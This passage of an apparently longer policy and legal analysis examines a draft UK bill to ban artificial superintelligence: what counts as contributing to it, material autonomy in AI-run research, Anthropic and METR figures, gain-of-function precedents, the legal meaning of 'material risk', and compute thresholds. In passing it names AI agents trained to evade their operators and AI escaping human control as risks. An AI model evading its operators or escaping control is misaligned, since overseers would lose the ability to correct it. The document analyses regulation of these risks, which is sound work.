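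The Home Secretary has the better argument on the wording. Clause 29 refers expressly to a precursor skill, while the conditions in clause 26 refer to "any activity" and do not mention precursors. Even the list in clause 7(2) is not exhaustive ("include, but are not limited to"), and it explains the word "facilitate", not "contribute". The bill's main purpose would also be hard to achieve if a laboratory could continue with a dangerous new method until Parliament had voted to list it.

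Statements by the bill's supporters favour some limit. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* describes precursors as tools, techniques and resources that are "critical" to developing ASI, and accepts that they often have ordinary uses. A judge would not treat a campaign group's article as evidence of what Parliament intended. Under *Pepper v Hart* (1992), however, courts can consult a clear statement in Parliament by a bill's promoter if the text is ambiguous. Sobel's speech, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, contrasted AI that promises "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity" with a superintelligence that would not be a tool at all. This suggests he did not want to stop ordinary AI research, but he did not explain how to tell when such research contributes to ASI.

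A court would probably accept that unlisted work can contribute, but not that everything useful to AI does. British export controls on sensitive technology offer one possible limit. They generally cover only technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a controlled level of performance, and they exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. Under that approach, a method for teaching AI agents to evade their operators could contribute to ASI, but better cooling for computers would not. Clause 26 has no such limit, and a judge might be reluctant to add one.

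Other drafters have handled this problem differently. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* covers activities that "substantially increase the risk" of ASI being created, including specified precursor steps. It would also presume that anyone who exceeded its limits without authorisation was trying to create ASI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrict AI systems that could help to create a superintelligence, which would give officials a particular system to examine. The U.S. Senate's *S. 321* (2025), introduced by Senator Josh Hawley, is at least as open-ended as clause 26, since its stated purpose is to prohibit Americans from "advancing artificial intelligence capabilities" within China.

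### Material autonomy

Automated AI research and development, the one accelerant that ministers must list, is the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to do a substantial part of AI research. Clause 6 defines such research broadly, from choosing hypotheses and designing experiments to producing training data and designing AI chips. An AI system acts with material autonomy if two things are true:

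- it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research; and
- no natural person has specified or approved them in advance of each material stage of the work's direction or design.

Whether an AI system is acting with material autonomy therefore depends largely on when a human approves its work. Suppose a system proposes twelve experiments in the evening. If a researcher reads the proposals and approves six before they run, the system is not acting with material autonomy. If it runs all twelve overnight and the researcher reads the results the next morning, it probably is acting with material autonomy.

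As written, the definition is easy to evade. Clause 5 disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but clause 6 has no such wording. A researcher who approved 200 plans in an hour without reading them could therefore claim that the research was outside the ban, although a court might hold that approving a plan requires reading it. Automated approval would not satisfy clause 6, because an AI system is not a natural person. For example, Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its code, which would not be enough on its own.

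In another cross-reference error, the definition of material autonomy in subsection (3) refers to the research described in "subsection (3)" when it must mean subsection (2). The House of Lords held in *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000) that courts can correct drafting mistakes as obvious as this one.

### How laboratories use AI in research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI systems are increasingly integral to research at leading AI companies. Anthropic, an American developer, has published figures that show how a British laboratory might soon work.

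By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is only weak evidence of material autonomy, because an engineer may have specified exactly what the code should do. Anthropic also reports that engineers still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. This is stronger evidence, because a system that chooses its own method can meet the first half of the definition.

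In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude tested the settings one at a time, found the obscure debugging option causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. If Claude chose each step without approval, this was probably materially autonomous work, since clause 6 covers AI engineering as well as research, but few people would call it a step towards superintelligence.

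*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports figures that Anthropic released in September 2026. According to these figures, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Neither the supervision nor the 26% figure shows how much of the research was materially autonomous under clause 6. A supervisor can watch an experiment without having approved its design, and a model could lead a project in which a person approved every stage.

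Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. However, researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and development did not depend on fully autonomous contributions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

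METR described its estimates as very uncertain, and outsiders cannot check them properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. But if METR is right, the ban on automated research could miss much of the acceleration, because an assistant whose user approves each stage does not act with material autonomy, however much faster it makes the user. The Home Secretary would have to rely on the wider meaning of "contributing" to cover this work, but that meaning could cover almost everyone in a laboratory who uses an AI assistant.

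### Whether the Home Secretary could stop safety research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. In April 2026, Anthropic described a project in which Claude-powered agents worked on an open alignment problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured success by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

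The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had chosen the problem and created the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment, so clause 6 would probably cover the project. Once ministers had listed automated research, a British laboratory that deliberately ran a similar project would contravene clause 14, which would satisfy the first condition for a suspension notice. The Home Secretary could also cite the definition of an accelerant to support a belief that the project contributed to ASI.

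Under clause 7(3), the laboratory would not be able to defend intentionally developing ASI by citing the intended benefits. Under clause 8, a court deciding whether somebody was reckless must consider extra precautions, but not those designed to manage the risks from an ASI rather than prevent one. The drafters evidently did not want laboratories to justify building a superintelligence by promising to control it.

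There is a good case for including safety research. AI agents that look for better ways to supervise a model could look for ways to make it more powerful if somebody changed the scoring rules. An exemption would also encourage laboratories to relabel their other work as safety research. But people need to control the models that already exist, and the agents did far better on this problem than the human researchers.

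Human approval could resolve much of the conflict. If the agents stopped after each round of experiments and a researcher approved the next round, they would no longer have material autonomy. This would slow the work but probably preserve most of the benefit.

### Seven test cases

The cases below assume that ministers have listed only what the bill requires. Each case considers whether the activity contributes to ASI, but a suspension notice would also require a contravention.

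| Activity | Assumed facts | Does it contribute to ASI? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | A company trains a stronger version of a tool that writes and repairs software | Yes, if the tool becomes materially better at hacking independently |
| Published training method | A researcher publishes a way to train models with half the compute | Yes in the ordinary sense, but it is not on any list |
| Interpretability research | People study the inside of an existing model to detect deception | Probably not |
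| Chip-design tool | An AI system designs AI chips without human approval at each stage | Yes |
| Data vendor | A firm sells recordings of experts breaking into practice networks, for training AI | Yes |
| University model | Students train a small model that hacks far less well than commercial ones | Probably not, although it meets the working test |
| Cloud provider | A company rents out chips for a very large training run | Only if the customer's run does |

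Training a better coding assistant is a different activity from selling the existing one. A firm that uses the assistant to maintain its payroll software does not bring ASI closer. If a laboratory used the same product for AI research, its contribution would depend on how much of that work it delegated. Anthropic found in a survey of its staff that most could fully delegate only 0 to 20% of their work. Its later paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding assistant, Claude Code, was working autonomously for longer. A laboratory could therefore gradually automate its research without changing the product it used.

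The published training method would help anyone trying to build ASI, including people outside the UK. But once the method was public, the researcher would have no ongoing activity for a notice to stop. The Home Secretary would therefore have to act before publication, and a court would then have to consider the researcher's freedom of expression.

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network. Studying a model does not make it more capable. The findings might later help somebody train a better model, but so might most research in statistics. Interpretability research would count as contributing to superintelligence if AI agents chose and tested the hypotheses themselves, because clause 6 has no exception for research into how models work.

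The chip-design tool clearly falls within clause 6, which includes designing "specialised hardware" for AI. It would fall outside if engineers approved the design at each stage, or if it designed chips for washing machines. Conventional design software probably would not count as an AI system, because its developers specify its behaviour in advance.

The data vendor's recordings are designed to improve a precursor skill, so selling them would facilitate ASI under clause 7(2). Selling labelled X-rays for training medical AI would not count as facilitation under that clause. The filtering rules in clause 13 apply to AI developers, so a vendor that does not develop AI systems would not break them by leaving dangerous material in its data.

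The students' model illustrates a weakness in the bill's test. Under clause 13, an improvement is material if an expert would see "a meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity", which appears to mean an increase over the system's own earlier version. Suppose the students' model could at first break into 1 of 50 practice networks and later into 10, while commercial models could break into 31. The improvement would be material, and clause 8 would presume a substantial risk. But a weaker version of what already exists adds almost nothing to anyone's ability to build ASI, so the Home Secretary would struggle to justify a notice.

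Customers can use a cloud provider's chips to forecast the weather or to train a dangerous model, so the provider's contribution to superintelligence depends on what its customers do. A provider that did not know how its chips were being used could still receive a notice, because clause 26 concerns the risk from an activity, not anyone's intention. ControlAI itself opposes a purely domestic ban on data centres, which it calls "unilateral disarmament".

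### The pause on gain-of-function research

The United States has already tried to halt a class of research because of what it might produce. Gain-of-function research can make a virus more harmful or easier to spread, sometimes to learn how a pandemic might start. In October 2014, the government paused new federal funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the respiratory route, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

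The pause covered any influenza virus, not only the most dangerous strains. It did not cover tests of naturally occurring viruses unless researchers could reasonably expect the tests to make the viruses more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, explained in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* that the head of a funding agency could also exempt work that public health or national security urgently required.

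HHS described the ongoing work that met the test as a "small subset". The government stopped the part it funded through contracts, but only asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. NIH's director, Francis Collins, said in December 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had since allowed ten of them to continue. The original test had evidently covered a good deal of work that officials were willing to fund after reviewing it more closely.

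The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall complained that the wording was unclear. Viruses mutate constantly, he told Scientific American, so it is hard to say how much deliberate mutation researchers could reasonably anticipate would make a virus more dangerous. The government responded by letting funding officers and researchers decide this for each grant. NIH (2017) announced the end of the pause on 19 December 2017.

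President Trump revived the idea in May 2025 with Executive Order 14292, which covers research on infectious agents and toxins generally. NIH's leadership asked staff at its infectious disease institute to identify projects that might fall under the order's definition. The staff listed them, then shortened the list after assessing which projects met the definition. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

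The two episodes show that what a vague test covers depends heavily on who applies it. In 2014 officials discussed doubtful cases with the researchers, whereas in 2025 the leadership wanted to pause every possible case first. A Home Secretary using clause 26 could similarly ask a laboratory about its experiments before acting, or suspend anything that might contribute to superintelligence.

The 2014 test was much narrower than clause 26. It named three kinds of virus and two dangerous properties, and scientists can measure whether an altered virus spreads more easily between laboratory animals. It also applied only to experiments that were themselves expected to produce the dangerous virus. The government did not pause the development of better gene-sequencing machines, even though they help people who alter viruses. Under the literal wording of clause 26, the AI equivalent of a sequencing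 machine could count as a contribution.

The pause was also much milder, because withholding public money did not make the research illegal and a scientist with private funding could continue. The government already had a description of each project from its grant application. A Home Secretary would usually have to find out what a private laboratory was doing before judging whether it contributed to ASI, and could then stop the work whoever was paying for it.

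## How much risk is a material risk

Clause 26 allows the Home Secretary to suspend an activity only if there is a "material risk" that it will contribute to superintelligence, so a merely conceivable risk is not enough. ControlAI's draft does not define "material risk", although it does define a material improvement in a skill. A court would therefore look at how judges have interpreted "material" in other areas of law.

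### "Material" and "substantial" in English law

In personal injury cases "material" is a low threshold. *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956) concerned a steelworker who developed lung disease after breathing silica dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. Lord Reid said in the House of Lords that any contribution to the disease was material unless it was too small to matter in law. The case was Scottish, but English courts follow it.

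*Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) shows how low the threshold can be. Enid Costello had breathed small amounts of asbestos dust at the factory where she worked. The trial judge estimated that this raised her risk of mesothelioma, a cancer, from about 24 to about 28 in a million. The UK Supreme Court held the employer liable for materially increasing the risk. However, Costello had already died of the disease, and the courts had created this rule because doctors cannot tell which exposure to asbestos causes a mesothelioma.

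The phrase "material risk" is best known from medicine. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told a diabetic woman that her baby's shoulders had a 9–10% risk of getting stuck during birth, because the doctor thought serious injury very unlikely. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it. Materiality therefore could not be judged by percentage alone, since it also depended on how the injury would affect the patient's life, the benefits of the treatment and the alternatives.

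A Home Secretary could cite *Montgomery* to argue that even a small chance of a terrible outcome is material. A developer could reply that the same judgment takes account of benefits and alternatives, which clause 26 does not mention. The developer could also point out that halting a training run can be far more expensive than warning a patient, so a risk that justifies a warning may not justify a halt.

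Clause 8 requires a "substantial" risk for the criminal offence of reckless development, but "substantial" is no clearer than "material". In *Attorney-General v English* (1982), a case about press reports that might prejudice a trial, the House of Lords held that a "substantial risk" was any risk that was not remote. In *R v Golds* (2016), a case about a partial defence to murder, the UK Supreme Court recognised that "substantial" can mean either more than trivial or weighty, and preferred the second meaning in that context.

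The drafters presumably meant a material risk to be lower than a substantial one, because a notice is less drastic than a life sentence. But if "substantial" meant only "not remote", a lower threshold would let the Home Secretary act on remote risks. The two terms therefore fit together better if "substantial" means weighty. However, the presumption in clause 8 suggests a lower threshold for "substantial", because a meaningful improvement in hacking is enough to trigger it, even though that may bring ASI hardly any closer. A court would probably take a middle course and read "material risk" in clause 26 as a risk that is real rather than fanciful, and serious enough for a reasonable minister to consider stopping the work.

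### California's foreseeable and material risk

California uses the word "material" in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve broadly the same conduct as in the FRONTIER Act's definition: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or an escape from control.

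Legislators changed these terms late in the process. The July 2025 draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). That draft also covered a model that only assisted in a cyberattack. The final version lowers the casualty threshold but requires the model to act more independently in an attack.

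SB 53 does not define "material" either, but this causes less trouble than in clause 26 because the Act specifies the harm in question. An evaluator can at least describe how a model might help someone release a pathogen and estimate how many people could die.

| Provision | Level of risk | What might happen | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 26 | Material | The activity contributes to the development of ASI | Suspension notice |
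| Clause 29 | Material | A precursor skill harms UK security | Emergency direction |
| Clause 8 | Substantial | The activity develops ASI or facilitates its development | Possible conviction, if the developer also behaved unreasonably |
| SB 53 | Foreseeable and material | A model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in losses | Duties to assess, publish and report |

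SB 53 also requires much less of developers than a halt. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted regulation to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. SB 53, its successor, dropped the prohibition and concentrated on transparency. California thus accepted an undefined level of risk as grounds for requiring disclosure, which is a weak precedent for using one to require a halt. The FRONTIER Act does apply its similar definition to a halt, but only where the risk is imminent.

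### A worked example

The risk in clause 26 combines several uncertainties. Suppose that a British laboratory is training an AI agent to find and exploit software flaws, and that the Home Secretary's advisers make these estimates, which are invented for illustration:

- There is a 90% chance that the laboratory will finish the run if nobody stops it.
- If it finishes, there is a 40% chance that the agent will have an ability no earlier system had.
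- If the agent has such an ability, there is a 10% chance that somebody will eventually build ASI and use what the laboratory learned.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 3.6%. But clause 26 refers to the risk from the "continuation" of the activity, so the minister should probably assume that the run will go ahead, which raises the figure to 4%. The chance that the laboratory will carry on still matters when the minister decides whether to use the power, because suspending a project that its managers are about to cancel would achieve little.

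The Home Secretary can be very confident that a small risk exists. Suppose that anything above 1% counts as material and that every adviser's estimate lies between 2% and 6%. The Home Secretary can then firmly believe that there is a material risk, although the run will probably contribute nothing to superintelligence. Now suppose that half of the advisers put the risk at 0.1% and the other half at 7.9%. The average is 4%, which is above the threshold, but half of the advisers think the risk is well below it. The bill leaves open whether the Home Secretary may legally rely on the average.

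The risk "of contributing" also differs from the risk that ASI results. Suppose that somebody has a 10% chance of building ASI by 2040 if the laboratory stops, and a 10.2% chance if it continues. The difference is small because other developers would usually find another route. These figures are consistent with the 4% estimate, because the laboratory's work could be useful to whoever builds ASI without being necessary. The same run then presents very different risks, depending on how one reads the clause:

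| Meaning of the risk | Size |
|---|---|
| The run produces a new ability that could help with ASI, whether or not anybody ever builds it | 40% |
| Somebody builds ASI and uses what the laboratory learned | 4% |
| The run increases the chance that anybody builds ASI | 0.2 percentage points |

The highest figure is 200 times the lowest. The wording of clause 26 allows the highest figure, because people can contribute to the development of something that is never completed. For example, a mason who lays the foundations of a cathedral has contributed to it even if it is never finished. The lowest figure is the most relevant to the bill's purpose, since it measures how much danger a notice could prevent. A court would probably choose a reading that gives a figure closer to 4% than to 0.2 percentage points, because "contributing" does not ordinarily mean making the decisive difference.

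### Small probabilities of an extreme loss

Supporters of a low threshold can argue from expected harm, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability:

1. A risk's importance depends on its expected harm.
2. An ASI that escaped human control could kill everyone.
3. Even a tiny probability of that outcome therefore gives a large expected harm.
4. A risk with a large expected harm is material.

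The UK has about 69 million people, so a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all would cause about 69 deaths in expectation. Some experts think the danger from AI as a whole is far greater. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. But that was his personal estimate for the whole industry, and a minister could not apply it to a single laboratory.

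The argument's fourth step is a problem because almost any AI research would qualify as a material risk. If a student project had a one-in-100-million chance of leading to human extinction, the expected loss would be about 80 lives. Nobody has a method for distinguishing such a probability from one a thousand times smaller. On this reading, the word "material" would also exclude nothing, whereas courts generally assume that Parliament included a word for a reason.

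At such small probabilities, halting a run can carry comparable risks. The suspended laboratory might have discovered a way to control dangerous systems, or its customers might move to a less careful developer. A Home Secretary who counts a one-in-a-million chance that the run causes a disaster should also count a one-in-a-million chance that it prevents one, and weighing the two then gives no clear answer on whether to suspend.

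These objections do not defeat a more modest version of the argument. Family courts already require a lower probability when the feared harm is graver. In *Re H* (1996), the House of Lords considered when a court could put a child into care because the child was "likely" to suffer significant harm. The judges held that a real possibility was enough if nobody could sensibly ignore it given the gravity of the feared harm, but that a court had to infer it from proven facts. A similar rule for clause 26 would let the Home Secretary act on a 4% risk of contributing to ASI, but not on every conceivable risk.

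### Many small contributions

If superintelligence comes from thousands of small improvements, a legal test applied to each one separately may never stop any of them. Suppose 200 projects each raise the chance of ASI by 0.1 percentage points. Together they add 20 points, but none would meet a one-point threshold. A supporter of the bill could conclude that the Home Secretary should judge each project as part of the group.

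This argument has three premises: that many small contributions could together produce ASI, that each would look harmless in isolation, and that people share responsibility for what they jointly cause. The philosopher Derek Parfit defended a version of the last premise in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases a victim's pain too slightly for the victim to notice. He thought each acted wrongly because together they caused terrible pain. In *Bonnington*, an employer was similarly held liable for adding to dust that also came from elsewhere.

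Parfit's torturers all do the same thing and can foresee the result, whereas AI developers do very different things, mostly for other reasons, and contribute in far from equal amounts. A company training one of the world's largest models may contribute more than a hundred university groups combined. Judging each project by the total contribution of all 200 would ignore these differences and allow the Home Secretary to suspend any of them.

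The argument also gives suspension notices less support than it appears to, because a notice to one company would reduce the total by only 0.1 points and leave the other 199 projects running. A rule that applied to all of them, such as a limit on compute, would work much better. The case for a suspension notice is therefore strongest where a single project accounts for an unusually large share of the risk.

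### Whether somebody else would do the work anyway

Opponents of a halt often argue that stopping one laboratory changes nothing, because other developers want the same results and would soon achieve them. If they are right, the laboratory's own work arguably creates no material risk. This argument is especially relevant to a British notice because frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China.

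The weakest premise is that others would soon develop artificial superintelligence without the laboratory's help. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is about six to seven months behind American AI, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. Trailing developers can train on the leaders' outputs, copy techniques that have already proved efficient and hire people who know what worked. Stopping a leader can therefore slow its followers too.

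These estimates concern two national industries, so they cannot predict the effect of suspending one British company, but they suggest how to assess the argument in a particular case. If the laboratory is repeating what three foreign companies did last year, suspending it would achieve little because others hardly need its results. If it has an unpublished method that nobody else is close to finding, a notice could delay the method's spread by months or years. Even a seven-month delay could be valuable if researchers used it to improve safeguards.

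Another problem with the argument is that every developer could use it. Each of five laboratories could claim that its own work made no difference because the other four would continue, even though ASI would not arrive if all five stopped. Clause 26 offers little basis for this defence, because the minister must consider whether continuing the activity creates a risk, not whether the risk would exist without it. The point would be stronger as an argument about proportionality, since it is hard to justify an expensive halt that achieves nothing.

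### Reviewing a risk on which experts disagree

A Home Secretary defending a notice would certainly cite the AI Security Institute. Burnham's warning to MPs on 30 November drew on the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, written by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). The Straits Times reports in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that the directors were "highly uncertain" about their forecast but found "no reliable evidence" that safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

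The letter's caveats would help a developer. Inc. Russia (2026) reported that the institute did not know when or how much AI development would accelerate. Shortages of compute and training data could slow it, as could AI systems' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the institute's figures came from the developers' own assessments. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, notes that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

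Other experts are less cautious. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the current acceleration compounds, though she called this a "naive extrapolation". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasised METR's finding of no observed bottlenecks to further acceleration at Anthropic, but accepted that some could still appear. The institute and these two writers disagree more about whether the acceleration will continue than about what is happening now. Toner and colleagues found similar disagreement at an expert workshop in July 2025, where participants had different assumptions about how far AI research could be automated.

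Surveys give a judge little help in deciding how much risk is material. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median estimate was 5% among those who estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. It was 10% among others who estimated the chance of the same outcome specifically because people could not control AI. Losing control is only one way the outcome could happen, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first. The survey also predates the events of 2026, and none of its respondents was assessing a particular training run.

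British officials have changed their emphasis since then. In October 2023, a government paper found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, while the Government Office for Science considered one "highly unlikely", as City A.M.'s *No10* reported. Those statements are compatible, and they show why a danger cannot count as a material risk just because it can't be ruled out, since almost nothing about a future technology can be.

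A judge would not try to decide which experts were right. In *R v Monopolies and Mergers Commission, ex parte South Yorkshire Transport* (1992), a merger inquiry depended on whether an area was "a substantial part of the United Kingdom". The House of Lords held that the term was imprecise enough for reasonable people to apply it differently, so the courts could intervene only if the commission's answer was irrational. "Material risk" is at least as imprecise. The Court of Appeal took a similar approach to scientific predictions in *R (Mott) v Environment Agency* (2016). Although a lower court had found too little evidence to justify limits on a salmon fisherman's catch, the Court of Appeal held that judges should be slow to reject a regulator's technical assessment.

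A court could still catch certain mistakes. It could ask whether the minister had evidence about this laboratory or only about AI in general, whether anybody had considered contrary advice, and which risk the minister had assessed. In the worked example, a judge would not need to know when superintelligence will arrive to see that a minister had wrongly treated the 10.2% chance that somebody builds ASI as the risk from the laboratory's run.

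Waiting for agreement could defeat the purpose of the power. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports the institute's warning that signs of AI systems improving themselves may appear only after the process has begun. The *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the same dilemma: acting early may prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could make mitigation impossible. This is a good reason to let a minister act despite disagreement, but the minister and the court still need to know what they are supposed to measure.

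### Three tighter wordings

Parliament could define the risk by the difference the activity makes, for example as "a real risk that the activity will significantly increase the likelihood that any person develops an ASI system". This would tie the notice to the danger it could prevent and exclude work that merely repeats what others have done. The laboratory in the worked example would probably fall outside this definition, since its run adds only 0.2 percentage points. But every developer would argue that somebody else would do the work anyway, and the government would have to forecast what foreign competitors would do.

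Another option is to follow SB 53 and require a foreseeable and material risk that the activity will produce a system that materially contributes to a stated number of deaths or amount of damage. Judges and engineers would find this test much easier to apply. It would cover the hacking agent if the agent could disable hospitals, but not research that is dangerous only because of what it might lead to, such as a project to automate AI research. ControlAI wrote the bill largely to stop that kind of work.

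The smallest change would be to keep "material risk" and define it with tests already in the draft. A risk could be material if "a person with relevant expertise would, on the evidence reasonably available, consider it serious enough to justify stopping the activity, having regard to its likelihood, the gravity of the possible harm, the effect on lawful work and whether milder measures would suffice". The expert comes from clause 13 and most of the other considerations from clause 29. The Home Secretary could still act on an uncertain danger, but would have to explain why it justified stopping this particular activity. But when experts disagree, a determined minister could usually find one who supported the decision. Requiring the minister to publish the range of estimates, and to state exactly what each one measured, would make it harder to hide disagreement among experts.

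## Compute limits, capability tests and lists of research

Clause 26 leaves the Home Secretary to judge whether an activity creates a material risk. Parliament could instead write a limit into law, so that anyone who crossed it would have to stop, regardless of the Home Secretary's view of the danger. The limit could be an amount of compute, a score on a test of a dangerous capability, or a list of banned research.

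### Counting the operations in a training run

Engineers estimate the size of a training run with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. When a network processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used this estimate, about six operations per parameter for each token, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It leaves out some smaller calculations, but an official could do it on paper.

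Meta used more than 10²⁵ operations to train the largest of the Llama 3.1 models it released in July 2024, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. It used fewer than 10²⁵ to train the 70-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens.

- Larger model: 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵
- Smaller model: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

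A law with a limit of 10²⁵ would cover the first and ignore the second, although the same company trained both on similar data.

When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should count only those, because the rest require no calculation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model above the limit.

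The same arithmetic shows how much equipment a developer needs. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that rate during training. A thousand such chips would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. To perform 10²⁵ in the same time, a developer would need ten thousand chips. The main attraction of a compute limit is that officials can find a cluster of that size from its electricity use, purchase records and landlord.

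### The American pause and the MIRI agreement

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Landes reports that the pause covers systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and lasts until a federal safety and review process is operating. The sponsors' early summary gave no compute threshold and said the pause would end once a new federal agency was "up and running" and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times.

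Unlike a suspension notice, the bill's pause would not require anyone to identify a dangerous laboratory, form a belief about it or write down grounds. Every developer above the threshold would have to stop at once, even one whose model only forecast the weather, if the bill's definition of an AI system covered that model. A company that broke the pause could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and an individual could face up to 20 years in prison.

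Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, have drafted much tighter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval, and it would monitor them. Developers could do smaller runs freely, and people could keep using existing AI.

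The upper limit would rule out new versions of models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. They chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely would weigh the two mistakes differently, since the limit would also stop a great deal of useful work.

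To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check whether each large group of chips was training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues argue that this is practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. That argument holds for the prohibition but less well for the lower limit, because on the assumptions above ten chips, few enough to fit in a cupboard, could perform 10²² operations in 29 days.

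Other laws and bills use compute thresholds to impose milder requirements. The EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has extra testing and reporting duties. The Senate bill S. 2938 sets its threshold for an advanced system at 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket, and would require developers of such systems to submit to federal testing.

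| Text | Operations | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | 10²² | The run needs approval and monitoring |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | The run is prohibited |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer must notify the European Commission and take on extra duties |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ | Development pauses until federal review is operating |
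| S. 2938 | 10²⁶ | The developer must submit to federal testing |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | The Act covers the developer, but a halt needs a finding of imminent catastrophic risk |

### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

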